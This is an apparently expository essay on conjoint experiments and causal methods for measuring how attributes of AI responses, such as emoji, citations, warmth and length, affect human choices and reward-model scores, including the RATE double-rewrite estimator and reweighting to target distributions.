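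In the immigration experiment, the test for a difference between Mexican and European immigrants gave p = 0.042, meaning that about 83 of the 2,000 redraws matched or exceeded the real result. The p-value for the AMCE was 0.27. Adding a measure of how much more warmly respondents felt toward their own ethnic group than toward others lowered the test's p-value to 0.019, although this measure was available for only 1,135 of the 1,396 respondents.

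Ham and colleagues also reanalyzed a study that had found a penalty for women running for president but not for Congress. For congressional candidates, the AMCE of gender had a p-value of about 0.9, while the new test gave about 0.03. The strongest interactions combined the candidate's gender and party with the respondent's party or interest in politics. Neither result is overwhelming evidence that the attribute matters.

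The test can also miss effects. Suppose researchers ran it on the version of the emoji example with an AMCE of zero and knew nothing about the raters. In the pooled choices, emoji lower a response's chance of winning by 17 points when both responses or neither have a worked example, and raise it by 17 points when only one does. This pattern involves emoji and the examples in both responses, so a regression limited to pairs of attributes would probably miss it. Recording a trait that separates the two groups, such as age, would make the effect much easier to find.

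### Comparing groups of raters

A simpler way to look for disagreement is to estimate effects separately for different groups. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between proposals for regulating AI. Overall, people preferred international rules to national ones. But respondents in China preferred national rules and those in the United States had no clear preference, so the overall result came from the other five countries. The experiment can't show why the countries differ, because it randomized the proposals and not the respondents' nationality.

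Comparing AMCEs between groups can be misleading when an attribute has more than two levels. In this invented example, experts and novices choose between responses of three lengths, and the last two columns show the experts' AMCE minus the novices':

| Length | Chosen by experts | Chosen by novices | Gap in AMCEs, baseline 100 words | Gap in AMCEs, baseline 400 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 40% | 50% | – | −20 points |
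| 200 words | 55% | 55% | +10 points | −10 points |
| 400 words | 55% | 45% | +20 points | – |

Experts and novices both choose 200-word responses 55% of the time. With 100 words as the baseline, the AMCE of 200 words is 15 points for experts and 5 for novices, so experts seem to like that length more. With 400 words as the baseline, it is 0 for experts and 10 for novices, so novices seem to like it more. All four AMCEs are correct as effects of changing the length, but they don't measure how much each group likes 200-word responses, because they also depend on how much each group likes the baseline.

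Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, use published studies to show that this can make the sign, size and statistical significance of group differences arbitrary. They recommend comparing marginal means (the percentages in the second and third columns), which don't need a baseline, and using an omnibus F-test, which tests all the differences between groups at once and gives the same result for any baseline.

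Marginal means from forced choices can't show that one group likes all the responses more than another group does, because each group has to choose exactly half of the responses it sees. Separate ratings can show this, but people use rating scales differently. Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal higher than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute mostly to habits in answering surveys.

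### Raters who contradict themselves

Groups can also seem to differ because one of them answers less carefully. Attention checks don't solve this, since Clayton and colleagues found substantial inconsistency even among attentive respondents. Researchers can show respondents some pairs twice and use how often their two answers agree to correct the estimates.

Suppose each choice has a probability τ of going against the rater's real preference, independently of the others. Two choices on the same pair agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

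A = (1 − τ)² + τ², which gives 1 − 2τ = √(2A − 1).

If a share m of raters really prefer a response, the share who choose it is (1 − τ)m + τ(1 − m), or τ + (1 − 2τ)m. Subtracting one share from another cancels the first τ, so every AMCE shrinks to 1 − 2τ times its true size (about 0.7 times at the usual 75% agreement). Dividing the estimate by 1 − 2τ corrects this. The margin of error grows in the same proportion, so the corrected estimate is larger but no more statistically significant.

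Each group needs its own correction. If experts agree with themselves 90% of the time and novices 62.5%, the factors are 0.89 and 0.5. A true effect of 10 points in both groups would then appear as about 9 points among experts and 5 among novices. The repeated pair should also come late enough that raters don't remember their first choice, because memory would raise their agreement and make the correction too small.

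The simple correction fails when errors are concentrated in certain pairs. Suppose that majority raters in the emoji example choose wrongly in 30% of the pairs that differ only in emoji, where they care least, and nobody makes other mistakes. The majority's individual AMCE shrinks from −0.25 to −0.10, while the minority's stays at +0.50. The overall AMCE therefore rises from 5 points to 14, and the simple correction would move it even further from the true value because it divides by a number below 1.

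Inconsistency is also not necessarily always error. Clayton and colleagues' model assumes that everyone has a definite preference in every pair, but some raters may have no preference between two similar responses. The uncorrected estimate is better for predicting what people will choose next time, since they will probably be just as inconsistent then.

### Reward models fitted to pooled choices

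A reward model usually learns from many raters' choices, from data that doesn't show who made which choice. In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell introduced the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the model's data, such as the rater's identity or goals. They proved that standard preference learning then ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option.

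The reason is visible in the Bradley–Terry formula. If all pairs are equally common, the best-fitting scores satisfy

Σ sigmoid(r(i) − r(j)) = Σ P(i preferred to j)

for every response i, where both sums run over the other responses j. The right side is i's average Borda count per rater, and the left side is the number of wins that the scores predict. Since a response with a higher score has more predicted wins, the scores must put the responses in the same order as their Borda counts. In the original emoji example, with its 60% majority, the results are:

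| Response | Average Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| Example and emoji | 2.4 | 1.26 |
| Example only | 2.2 | 0.96 |
| Emoji only | 0.8 | −0.96 |
| Neither | 0.6 | −1.26 |

The response with only an example would win a majority against each of the others, yet it ranks second in the fitted scores. The scores predict that 57% of raters would choose the version with emoji over it, but only 40% do. Training a chatbot on these scores would teach it to add emoji to every response.

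Researchers who looked only at the AMCE from a conjoint experiment would miss this problem. Bansak and colleagues prove that the AMCE is also proportional to a difference in expected Borda scores if the experiment draws the two profiles in each pair independently. Researchers could therefore take an AMCE of +5 points for emoji as confirmation of a reward model that favors emoji, though both result from the same kind of averaging.

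The outcome also depends on which pairs the developer collects. If the two responses in every pair either both had a worked example or both lacked one, 60% of raters would choose the response without emoji whenever only one had emoji. The fitted model would then subtract about 0.41 for emoji instead of adding 0.30. Siththaranjan and his co-authors suggest training reward models to predict a distribution of scores for each response, because a wide spread can reveal disagreement. A developer who knows which users like emoji could also fit separate scores for the two groups and give each the style it prefers.

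## How can one attribute of a written response be changed alone?

The conjoint design randomly assigns attributes such as length and tone to each response, but someone still has to write texts that match. In a table of attributes, a researcher can change "cites sources: yes" to "no" and leave the other rows alone. Removing the sources from a written response means deleting or rewording sentences, which makes it shorter and perhaps less certain in tone. Randomization determines which raters see which version, but it can't ensure that the versions differ only in the intended attribute.

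### Tables, new responses and rewrites

Researchers can present attributes in three ways, and the effect means something different in each.

| Presentation | What raters see | What the effect measures |
|---|---|---|
| Table | A list of attributes and their levels | Telling raters that a response has the attribute |
| Generated to order | A new response that a model wrote to match the profile | Giving the model that instruction, with everything it changes in the text |
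| Rewritten | An existing response, edited to have the attribute or to lack it | Making that edit, with any side effects |

The table gives the cleanest switch, but it tells raters about errors that they would otherwise have to notice themselves.

Instructing a model to change one attribute of a response can change other attributes too. A model asked to answer the rice question once warmly and once neutrally may give different storage times, or add an example to only one of the answers. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, warn that using a language model does not by itself remove confounding. The model has learned which words and ideas go together, so an instruction about one concept can shift others that usually accompany it. Comparing the two answers still gives a valid effect of the instruction, which is what a developer choosing between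 two system prompts needs, but it doesn't isolate the effect of warmth.

A counterfactual rewrite starts from a finished response and is meant to keep its facts and structure, so it comes closest to the definition of an attribute's causal effect, but it is still an approximation. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses rewrites to train reward models, calls ideal textual counterfactuals intractable and uses a language model's best attempt instead.

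### Edits that change other attributes

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) controlled their texts more tightly than most experiments do, but other attributes still changed. They asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to consider a risk budget that experts had recommended for a fictional city's flood barrier. Each person talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, using the same arguments and a fixed answer template for everyone. The researchers randomly varied whether the answers were warm and whether they were contextualized. Warm answers had greetings, praise and emojis, and contextualized answers explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. The researchers measured persuasion as the fall in participants' confidence in the experts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

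| Assistant | Words per answer | Reading ease | Fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no context | 97.5 | 26.4 | 11.5 |
| Neutral, with context | 118.5 | 39.6 | 4.4 |
| Warm, no context | 97.6 | 33.9 | 4.0 |
| Warm, with context | 118.8 | 44.3 | 8.2 |

Personal context made the neutral assistant about 7 points less persuasive. It also made the answers 21 words longer and easier to read, so the drop could come from the context itself, the extra words or the simpler language.

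Adjusting for length afterwards shrank the standardized effect of context on its own from −0.15 to −0.10, and it was no longer statistically significant. Adding readability to the model changed it to +0.03. Length and readability did not significantly predict persuasion either, so the analysis doesn't show that they were responsible for the effect. Yazan and colleagues conclude that their data can't separate the effects of length and readability from that of context. Their figures suggest this is because context accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in answer length, so few answers were long without context or short with it. That correlation alone would roughly triple the variance of the estimated effect of context.

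If adding context makes a response longer, adjusting for length changes the question from the total effect of adding context to its effect apart from length. Answering that question requires that nothing else influence both length and persuasion. If skeptical participants asked follow-up questions that drew longer answers, for example, adjusting for length would introduce a bias that the original randomized comparison didn't have.

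The design did make length an unlikely explanation for the drop in persuasion. Context added the same number of words to warm and neutral answers but made only the neutral ones less persuasive. Length could explain this only if extra words have a different effect in warm answers.

Yazan and colleagues recommend that future experiments match the length of answers across conditions. This would remove the 21-word difference, but at a fixed length, personal references would displace part of the argument, and padding the other answers instead would add filler. Experimenters can't add context while holding both the length and the rest of the content constant, so they have to choose one.

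### Attributes that readers infer

An edit that changes only one attribute of a text can still change what readers believe about the others. In the same experiment, contextualization raised the neutral assistant's warmth rating from 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, although it added no greetings, praise or emojis. That is over 40% of the increase that the warm style produced. Yazan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the emojis may have made the warm assistant seem less competent. They also cite a study of an AI search engine in which expressions of uncertainty such as "I'm not sure, but" lowered people's trust and their agreement with the answers. Deleting those words is a small edit, but it may lead readers to think the answer is more likely to be right.

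People make such inferences even when the attributes are listed in a table. Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, showed Americans imaginary candidates for mayor without naming a party and asked them to guess it. Respondents guessed that 70% of Black candidates were Democrats, but only 30% of white ones. An experiment that varies race and leaves out party therefore measures the combined reaction to race and the assumed party. Survey researchers say that such an experiment lacks information equivalence, meaning that changing the attribute also changes beliefs about other things.

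Stating a candidate's party stops voters from inferring it from race, but it also changes what the experiment estimates. Without party labels, the experiment estimates the total effect of race, including the effect of whatever voters infer from it, while with randomized labels it estimates a controlled effect of race when voters already know the party. To connect the two, Aklin and colleagues recommend a further experiment in which separate respondents see the same profiles and only report what they infer, because asking the people who choose could affect their choices.

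For AI responses, the attributes might be confidence and correctness. Suppose that separate raters, who can't check the answers, think 75% of confident responses and 50% of hedged ones are correct. In another experiment, every response carries a fact-check verdict, and a verdict of "correct" raises a response's chance of being chosen by 40 percentage points. Seeming more likely to be correct would then raise a confident response's chance by 0.25 × 40 = 10 points. If a confident tone raises the chance by 12 points when there are no verdicts, most of that effect comes from seeming correct.

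This simple multiplication assumes that tone matters equally under either verdict. More general versions drop that assumption but still assume that reading a verdict affects people in the same way as reaching the conclusion themselves, and that people who draw different inferences are otherwise alike after adjustment for their measured traits. Aklin and colleagues applied their method to about 4,500 respondents and found that a candidate's race affected preferences mainly through the party respondents assumed, while the effect of political experience was almost entirely direct. Their check on the assumptions had mixed results. Among Democratic respondents, the method overstated the advantage of Black candidates over white ones compared with an experiment that left party out.

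Developers may need either the total effect or the controlled effect. The total effect better predicts how chatbot users will vote, because they also draw conclusions from a chatbot's tone. The controlled effect shows whether users want confidence for its own sake. If they want it only as a sign of accuracy, rewarding a model for sounding certain makes it seem more accurate without making it more accurate.

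### Rewriting twice

Reward models are easier to study in one respect, because a researcher can score any number of versions of the same text. Reber and colleagues use this in their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), which corrects for some side effects of editing. A language model is given a response and an instruction such as "Adjust this answer so it's longer, but change *nothing* else."

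Let R(y) be the reward model's score for response y, and Re(y, w) the rewrite of y to level w, where 1 means that the text has the attribute and 0 that it doesn't. There are three ways to estimate the attribute's effect:

- Naive: the average of R(y) over responses with the attribute, minus the average over responses without it.
- Single rewrite: R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)) for a response with the attribute and R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y) for one without it, averaged over all responses.
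- Double rewrite, which is RATE: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) for a response with the attribute and R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) for one without it, averaged in the same way.

The double-rewrite estimator compares the score of a rewrite with the score of a rewrite of that rewrite, and doesn't use the original's score. Both texts have passed through the rewriter, so both contain the changes it tends to make.

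In one example, Reber and colleagues had a model rewrite a film review full of typos so that it no longer began with a vowel. The model also corrected the spelling, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the opening vowel but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of beginning with a vowel would therefore be −2 points, while the double-rewrite estimate is zero.

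In an invented example with a real effect, warmth adds 1 point to a response's score, and the rewriter's tidying adds 0.5 to any text that has been through it:

| Original | Score | Rewritten once | Rewritten twice | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 6.0 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Neutral | 5.0 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The single-rewrite errors happen to cancel when there are equal numbers of warm and neutral originals, so the average is correct. If 80% of the originals are warm, the average falls to 0.7. The double-rewrite estimate is 1.0 for any mix.

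### When the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimator is unbiased under two assumptions. One is that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Correcting every typo satisfies this, and so does correcting a random half of them, as long as the rewriter is equally thorough in both directions. The other is that the reward is additive:

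R = g(attribute, features the rewriter never changes) + h(features it may change).

The side effects then affect the score only through h, which has the same average after one rewrite as after two. Subtracting one average score from the other cancels h and leaves the change in g.

Side effects often depend on the direction of the rewrite. A model asked to change only an answer's length may add examples when lengthening it and remove them when shortening it. Both versions have then been through the rewriter, but the longer one has more examples, and RATE attributes their effect to length. The assumption also fails if changes build up, for instance if each rewrite makes the text more formal.

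Additivity fails when the attribute's effect depends on features that the rewriter also changes. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for warmth in a sloppy response but only 0.4 in a tidy one. RATE compares tidy texts with each other, so it reports 0.4, which is correct for tidy responses but not for the originals. Reber and colleagues offer the proof to show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer. They don't claim that its two assumptions generally hold.

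An attribute may have no clear meaning for some texts. When the researchers had a model rewrite a neutral question about folding clothes to be positive and then negative again, the result was a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". They look for such cases by reading the rewrites and avoid datasets where the attribute often doesn't apply.

In another of their samples, the original response asked what the user meant by "task rabbit". The rewriter, asked for a positive version, replaced that question with an explanation of what the company Task Rabbit does, and the score rose from 0.077 to 0.108. The negative version of that rewrite kept the explanation and scored 0.094. When both texts contain the explanation, the score difference is therefore less than half the single-rewrite difference.

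### Tests of RATE

Reber and colleagues tested the method on cases with a known answer. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and left the other reviews alone. A reward model should give lower scores to reviews with typos, but the first letter should not affect the score. As the share of misspelled words rose, the naive and single-rewrite estimates of the first letter's effect became increasingly negative, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

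The RATE paper also used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and estimated the effect of length on its score, which should be about zero. The reviews were selected so that length and positive sentiment ranged from unrelated to perfectly correlated. The naive estimate changed with the correlation. Both rewrite estimates stayed near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downward as the correlation grew, while RATE's did not.

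In the third test, the true effect of helpfulness was unknown, but it should not depend on how the researchers select the responses. As they selected responses to make helpfulness more correlated with complexity, the naive estimate grew, while the two rewrite estimates changed little, with RATE's changing less.

For several reward models that ranked highly on a public benchmark, naive estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger than RATE's, while those for sentiment were smaller. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known length bias of reward models may be mostly an artifact of naive evaluation. They also compared a model with a successor whose developers had tried to reduce several biases, including length bias. By RATE's estimate, the improvement was smaller than it had seemed, and the successor may have started to penalize complexity.

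The result for length needs some care. The naive comparison is between responses that were long and short to begin with, and a rewriter under orders to change nothing else may alter the length by much less. Part of the gap between the estimates could therefore reflect a smaller change in length. Reporting the effect per hundred words would help to settle this. The rewrites themselves are cheap: two for each of 25,000 film reviews cost about $60. (Other researchers have since used RATE to study how reward models treat flattery and vagueness.)

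An experimenter who shows human raters original responses next to rewritten ones is also testing whether they like the rewriter's style. Passing every response through the rewriter, including those that already have the right attribute level, removes this difference in style. It doesn't stop raters from inferring one attribute from another, because they will draw the same conclusions from a confident tone however many times a model has rewritten the text.

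### Adjusting for the rest of the text

Researchers can also compare texts that differ in many ways and adjust for the differences other than the attribute being studied. This requires overlap, meaning that texts with and without the attribute must have matching descriptions. But a complete description of a text reveals whether it is warm, for example, so no warm text has a neutral counterpart with the same description. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) describes this problem for embeddings and proposes removing the information about the attribute from them before adjusting.

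Imai and Nakamura's solution requires an open language model, whose internal representations researchers can access. The model either writes the texts or repeats existing ones word for word, and the researchers save its representation of each text, a list of 4,096 numbers in their application. People then rate the texts. A neural network compresses each representation into a smaller summary, the "deconfounder", while learning to predict the ratings separately for texts with and without the attribute. Because the network handles the attribute separately, the summary only has to capture the other features that affect ratings. A second model estimates the probability that a text with a given summary has the attribute, and the final estimate of the attribute's effect combines these probabilities with the predicted ratings.

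Their key assumption is separability, which means that the attribute can be changed without changing the other features that matter, and that those features do not determine the attribute. In simulations with a known effect, the method had little bias when the attribute was a military background and the confounders were sentiment and a topic combining politics and education. When the attribute and the main confounder were two topics that shared most of their keywords, every method performed badly, including theirs. The length and thoroughness of AI responses may be too entangled for this approach.

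Imai and Nakamura also reanalyzed an experiment in which voters rated politicians' biographies from 0 to 100. They estimated that mentioning military experience raised ratings by 4.9 points (95% interval 1.9 to 8.6), although only 7% of the ratings were of biographies that mentioned it. Two earlier methods, which learn their representation of the text from the data, gave estimates of −4.3 and +45.7 points. The second is hard to believe, though the true effect is unknown.

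Researchers can also make the adjustment before anyone sees a text. In *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments*, Ben-Michael and Branson (2026) have a model generate many texts with and without an attribute and convert them into embeddings. They then choose how often to show each text so that the two groups have similar average embeddings. If social media posts with profanity tend to be about different topics from those without it, the procedure more often shows posts on topics that occur in both groups. It also works with closed models because it doesn't require access to the model's internals. The estimated effect still includes the effects of any features that the embedding misses. A richer embedding misses less but makes it harder to find texts that match. Ben-Michael and Branson recommend a rich one because researchers can check whether the two groups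 of texts overlap, but not whether the embedding captures everything that matters.

All these methods require the researcher to name the attribute in advance. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) instead searches for the feature with the strongest effect. In its running example, an instructor wants to know which features of a course description raise enrollment. The method compares descriptions that have the same "remainder", meaning everything except the feature in question. To test formality, it calculates average enrollment twice, once giving more weight to the formal descriptions and once to the informal ones. This works only if both kinds occur among descriptions with the same remainder.

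In practice, the record of a text's other attributes may include only its content. If formal descriptions of the same content also tend to be longer, the comparison changes both formality and length, and Wibisono and Wang call the result a bundled policy. Researchers also have to read the texts that score high and low on the discovered feature to work out what it is. The method is therefore better suited to finding attributes to test than to testing them.

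### Checking the edits

Experimenters can find many faulty edits before they collect any choices. The most useful check is to have separate raters, who don't know the purpose of the study, read one version each and score it on the target attribute and several others. Word counts and readability formulas can measure some of these attributes, but a rater who judges correctness must know the subject.

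Many experiments check only that the target attribute changed. Both of Yazan and colleagues' manipulations passed this check. Warm answers averaged 5.4 for warmth, against 4.5 for neutral ones, and contextualized answers averaged 5.6 for personalization, against 3.9 for those without context. However, warmth ratings also differed between answers with and without context. Participants gave these ratings after deciding about the budget, so their opinion of the assistant's arguments may also have affected how warm they found it.

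Language models can do a first check of whether a rewrite changed only the target attribute. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tests three rewriting methods on the same 50 pairs of responses. Two models give each rewrite a single score from 1 to 10 for changing the target attribute and preserving the rest. One of them also wrote the rewrites, so it may miss unintended changes that it tends to make. A single score also doesn't show which other attribute changed.

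Another check is to rewrite a response twice, changing the attribute and then changing it back. If a reward model or blind raters score the result differently from the original, the rewriter has changed something else. Reber and colleagues found such a shift after rewriting responses for sentiment. To check methods that adjust for the rest of the text, Imai and Nakamura suggest having a person or a model alter only the target attribute, collecting new ratings, and seeing whether the estimated effect stays about the same.

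Using several rewriters guards against the quirks of any one of them. If warmth raises approval by 8 points with one model's rewrites and by 1 point with another's, the two models have probably made different edits. Similar results are weaker evidence that both models changed only warmth, since language models share habits such as correcting typos. For simple attributes, a script that deletes emojis or a reference list has fewer side effects than any model.

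An experiment also needs several texts for each attribute level. Ben-Michael and Branson describe a study of whether bystanders would intervene in a crime, which used four professionally made videos to vary the race of the victim and the perpetrator. The producers kept the location and other details fixed, but the results still depend on only four videos. For written responses, suppose that incidental differences in wording change a text's chance of winning with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. With one text per level, the difference between two levels has a standard error of about 11 points from wording alone, however many raters take part. Using ten independent texts per level reduces it to 3.6 points. Rewriting the same ten originals to both levels should reduce it further, because each pair shares most of its wording.

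## How realistic must the combinations of attributes be?

Drawing every attribute independently will eventually produce unrealistic combinations, such as a forty-word answer with ten citations, which few models would write, or a refusal that includes full instructions for the thing it refuses, which none would. Researchers can avoid these combinations by showing raters what models actually write, but that brings back the problems of existing votes. The natural correlations between attributes make the estimates less precise, and researchers can't estimate effects for combinations that never occur.

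Bansak and colleagues consider unusual profiles partly an advantage, because they let researchers separate the effects of attributes that normally occur together. They also note that in 2006 few people would have thought Barack Obama's biography a realistic profile for the next US president. Similarly, a combination that no model writes today may become common after further training. The choice of combinations still matters, even if raters react sensibly to every odd response, because the AMCE is an average over those combinations.

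### How the mix changes the AMCE

Suppose citations raise a correct response's chance of being chosen by 20 percentage points and lower an incorrect one's by 10, perhaps because they help raters to spot the error. The AMCE then depends on how many responses are correct:

| Share of responses that are correct | AMCE of citations |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10 = −4 points |
| 50% | 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = +5 points |
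| 90% | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = +17 points |

The raters are the same in every row. Two careful experiments could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether people like citations, and both conclusions could be correct for the responses used. The mix affects the AMCE only when the attribute interacts with others. If citations added 8 points to every response, correct or not, the AMCE would be 8 for any mix.

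In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai distinguish the uniform AMCE, which weights every combination equally, from the population AMCE, which weights each combination by its frequency in a target distribution the researcher specifies. The gap between the two depends on the size of the interactions and on how far the target is from uniform. In the example, the effect of citations is 30 points higher for correct responses than for incorrect ones, and a target with 90% correct responses is 40 points away from an even split. The population AMCE (+17) is therefore 30 × 0.4 = 12 points higher than the uniform AMCE (+5).

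Most researchers don't choose a target distribution for the attributes. De la Cuesta and colleagues reviewed conjoint studies in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% drew all attributes uniformly. Fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason in the main text for the distribution they used.

### Women running for Congress

De la Cuesta and colleagues showed how this can affect a conclusion by reanalyzing the study of women candidates. Ham and colleagues had found an effect of gender in that study that the AMCE missed. The study's 1,583 respondents each judged ten pairs of imaginary candidates described by thirteen attributes. Because the design drew attribute values uniformly, two-thirds of the Republican candidates were pro-choice or neutral on abortion. Among the 296 real Republican legislators, one counted as pro-choice and two as neutral.

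The reanalysis used the members of the 115th Congress as its target, separately for each party:

| Mix of congressional candidates | Effect of being a woman | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −0.09 points | −1.71 to 1.48 |
| Like real Republicans | −1.98 points | −3.54 to −0.42 |
| Like real Democrats | +5.69 points | 4.13 to 7.25 |

The uniform estimate suggests that being a woman makes no difference in congressional races, while the realistic mixes suggest that it hurts Republican candidates and helps Democratic ones. But nobody judged candidates drawn from the realistic mixes. De la Cuesta and colleagues fitted a model with all pairwise interactions to the original choices, treated that model as true, and simulated new experiments from it. The last two intervals therefore show how precise such experiments would be, not how uncertain the model is. When the researchers estimated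 the effects directly from the original data, with congressional and presidential candidates combined, the intervals were about three times as wide as in the simulation and both included zero. The direction of the change is plausible, but its size is much less certain than the table suggests.

The mix of attributes hardly mattered for presidential candidates, because gender interacted little with the other attributes. For congressional Democrats, the candidate's party explained less than a fifth of the difference between the uniform and realistic results. The rest came from many small interactions, such as one with defense policy. An experiment on AI responses could have the same problem if it matched its target only on correctness and ignored length, tone and format.

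### Drawing from the target or reweighting

Researchers can build the target into the experiment in several ways:

- Joint randomization draws whole combinations at their target frequencies. It assumes nothing about interactions, but it brings the natural correlations back.
- Marginal randomization draws each attribute separately at its own target frequency, for example with 90% of responses correct and 30% cited. It removes the correlations and requires only a separate count for each attribute.
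- Mixed randomization draws the attribute of interest evenly and everything else jointly from the target. For a single attribute this is usually the most precise design.

Marginal randomization gives the wrong estimate if an attribute's effect depends on the combination of two other attributes. Suppose citations add 20 points to responses that are both long and correct, and none to others. In the invented population from the first section, 40% of responses are long and correct, so the population AMCE is 8 points. Drawing length and correctness separately makes only 25% of responses long and correct, and the estimate falls to 5. De la Cuesta and colleagues recommend testing for such three-way interactions, though allowing for them changed little in the data on Congress.

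If the experiment has already used uniform draws, analysts can reweight the results. Each response gets the weight

w = 1 / P(level | everything else) × P*(everything else) / P(everything else),

where P is the probability in the experiment, P* is the probability in the target, and "everything else" includes the competing response. The estimate is the weighted share of cited responses that raters chose minus the weighted share of uncited ones. Responses that are common in the target but rare in the experiment count for more.

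Uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, a standard measure equal to (Σw)² / Σw². If half of an experiment's 8,000 responses are correct, reweighting to a target with 90% correct multiplies the weight of each correct response by 1.8 and of each incorrect one by 0.2. The effective sample size falls to about 4,900, or about 3,000 if the competing responses must match the target too. A mixed design with 90% correct responses would have avoided this loss. Reweighting also can't recover a combination the experiment never showed, however common it is in the target.

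### Which responses should count?

For elections, a legislature is a reasonable target. A company that studies AI responses has several possible targets, and the right one depends on the decision it has to make.

If a developer wants to change its current model, the natural target is current traffic, meaning the prompts users send and the responses they get. The effect still depends on the direction of the change. Suppose a citation adds 20 points to a correct response's score and subtracts 10 from an incorrect one's, and that 90% of the responses that now have citations are correct, compared with 60% of those without. Removing the existing citations would lower those responses' scores by an average of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 17 points, while adding citations to the others would raise theirs by only 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8. An average over all traffic would mix these two effects and give the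 wrong estimate for either change.

A company about to release a new model should use that model's responses to the same prompts. The new model may make fewer errors or write longer answers, so an effect measured on the old model's responses may not hold for the new one. The company can sample these responses before paying any raters, and a program can count the words and citations. Checking correctness costs more because someone has to do it.

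Training is harder to plan for because it changes the mix of responses. A developer who sees +17 points in current traffic might reward citations, and the model might then learn to attach them to wrong answers too. The effect for those answers is −10, but it has only a tenth of the weight in the current average. Nobody can sample responses from a future round of training, so the best a developer can do is check whether the conclusion holds across several plausible mixes. De la Cuesta and colleagues recommend the same when there is no natural target distribution.

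### Banning combinations

Restricted randomization, which bans some combinations, makes a design look more realistic, but the remaining combinations can still be far from any target. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (Fu and Li, 2025) specifies that the AMCE then covers only combinations that can occur with both levels of the attribute. In the earlier example with citations, the AMCE left out the 50-word responses. A ban can also change what the effect means.

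Suppose an experiment varies whether a response refuses a request and whether it contains no instructions, partial instructions or full ones, but the researchers exclude refusals that contain instructions. The AMCE of refusing then compares refusals only with responses that agree to help but give no instructions, because "no instructions" is the only level that occurs both with and without a refusal. A developer would rather know how people choose between a refusal and a response that gives instructions.

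Bansak and colleagues suggest drawing two such attributes jointly from a list of the combinations that make sense. Here the list would be "refuses", "helps partly" and "helps fully", and the experiment could compare any two of them. The experiment would no longer estimate separate effects of refusing and of leaving out the instructions, but those effects had little meaning because a response that gives full instructions hasn't refused.

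A forty-word answer with ten citations is odd but possible, so it makes more sense to include it rarely than to exclude it. Bansak and colleagues did this with hypothetical Democratic presidential candidates, who were four times as likely to be straight as gay, to resemble the likely field. But a rewriter that has to fit ten citations into forty words is more likely to change something else, and raters may react to the strangeness of the text.

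Researchers can look for such reactions by estimating the effects separately for typical and atypical responses. If citations add 8 points in common combinations and 7 in rare ones, the oddness of the rare ones has probably had little effect on the estimate. A large difference is harder to interpret, because it could come from raters' surprise or from ordinary interactions between attributes.

### Attention and salience

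An experiment can also be unrealistic in how many attributes it displays. Fu and Li describe a choice as a weighted sum, in which each attribute's value counts in proportion to the attention it gets and the weights add up to 1. If an experiment shows only some of the attributes that people would normally consider, those attributes share all the attention. Provided their relative weights stay the same, each one's effect on how much people value an option grows by the factor

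1 / (sum of the displayed attributes' normal weights).

Suppose a user normally gives correctness a weight of 0.5, clarity 0.3, citations 0.1 and tone 0.1. If an experiment displayed only citations and tone, and the user rescaled their weights to sum to 1, each would count 1 / 0.2 = 5 times as much as usual. Adding correctness to the display would reduce the factor to 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4. In both cases, each displayed attribute would also have a larger effect than usual on the chance that a response is chosen, though not necessarily by the same factor.

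Fu and Li tested this idea on 67 earlier experiments with imaginary candidates and found smaller gender effects in those with more attributes. Those experiments differed in many other ways, so Fu and Li also ran their own, in which 1,200 Americans saw candidates with two, four, six, eight or ten attributes. The effect of gender shrank between two and six attributes and then changed sign at eight. The downward trend was statistically significant but rests on only five estimates. A second experiment, which kept the levels within each pair close together, supports the idea less. The effect was largest with two attributes, but it was larger with ten than with four, six or eight.

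Inference is another possible explanation, besides attention. When a table leaves out a candidate's policies, people may infer them from the candidate's gender, as they inferred party from race in the experiment by Aklin and colleagues. More information would then shrink the effect of gender by making the inference unnecessary.

De la Cuesta and colleagues draw some evidence from a study by Erik Peterson (2017), which always showed a candidate's party and randomly showed or hid nine other attributes. Sharing the respondent's party raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by 61.8 percentage points when each other attribute appeared 20% of the time, and by 38.4 points when each appeared 80% of the time. Positions on abortion and government spending accounted for most of the drop, while the candidate's age made almost no difference. This suggests that people used party to guess the policies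 when they were hidden, although the attention theory could also explain the pattern if voters barely care about age.

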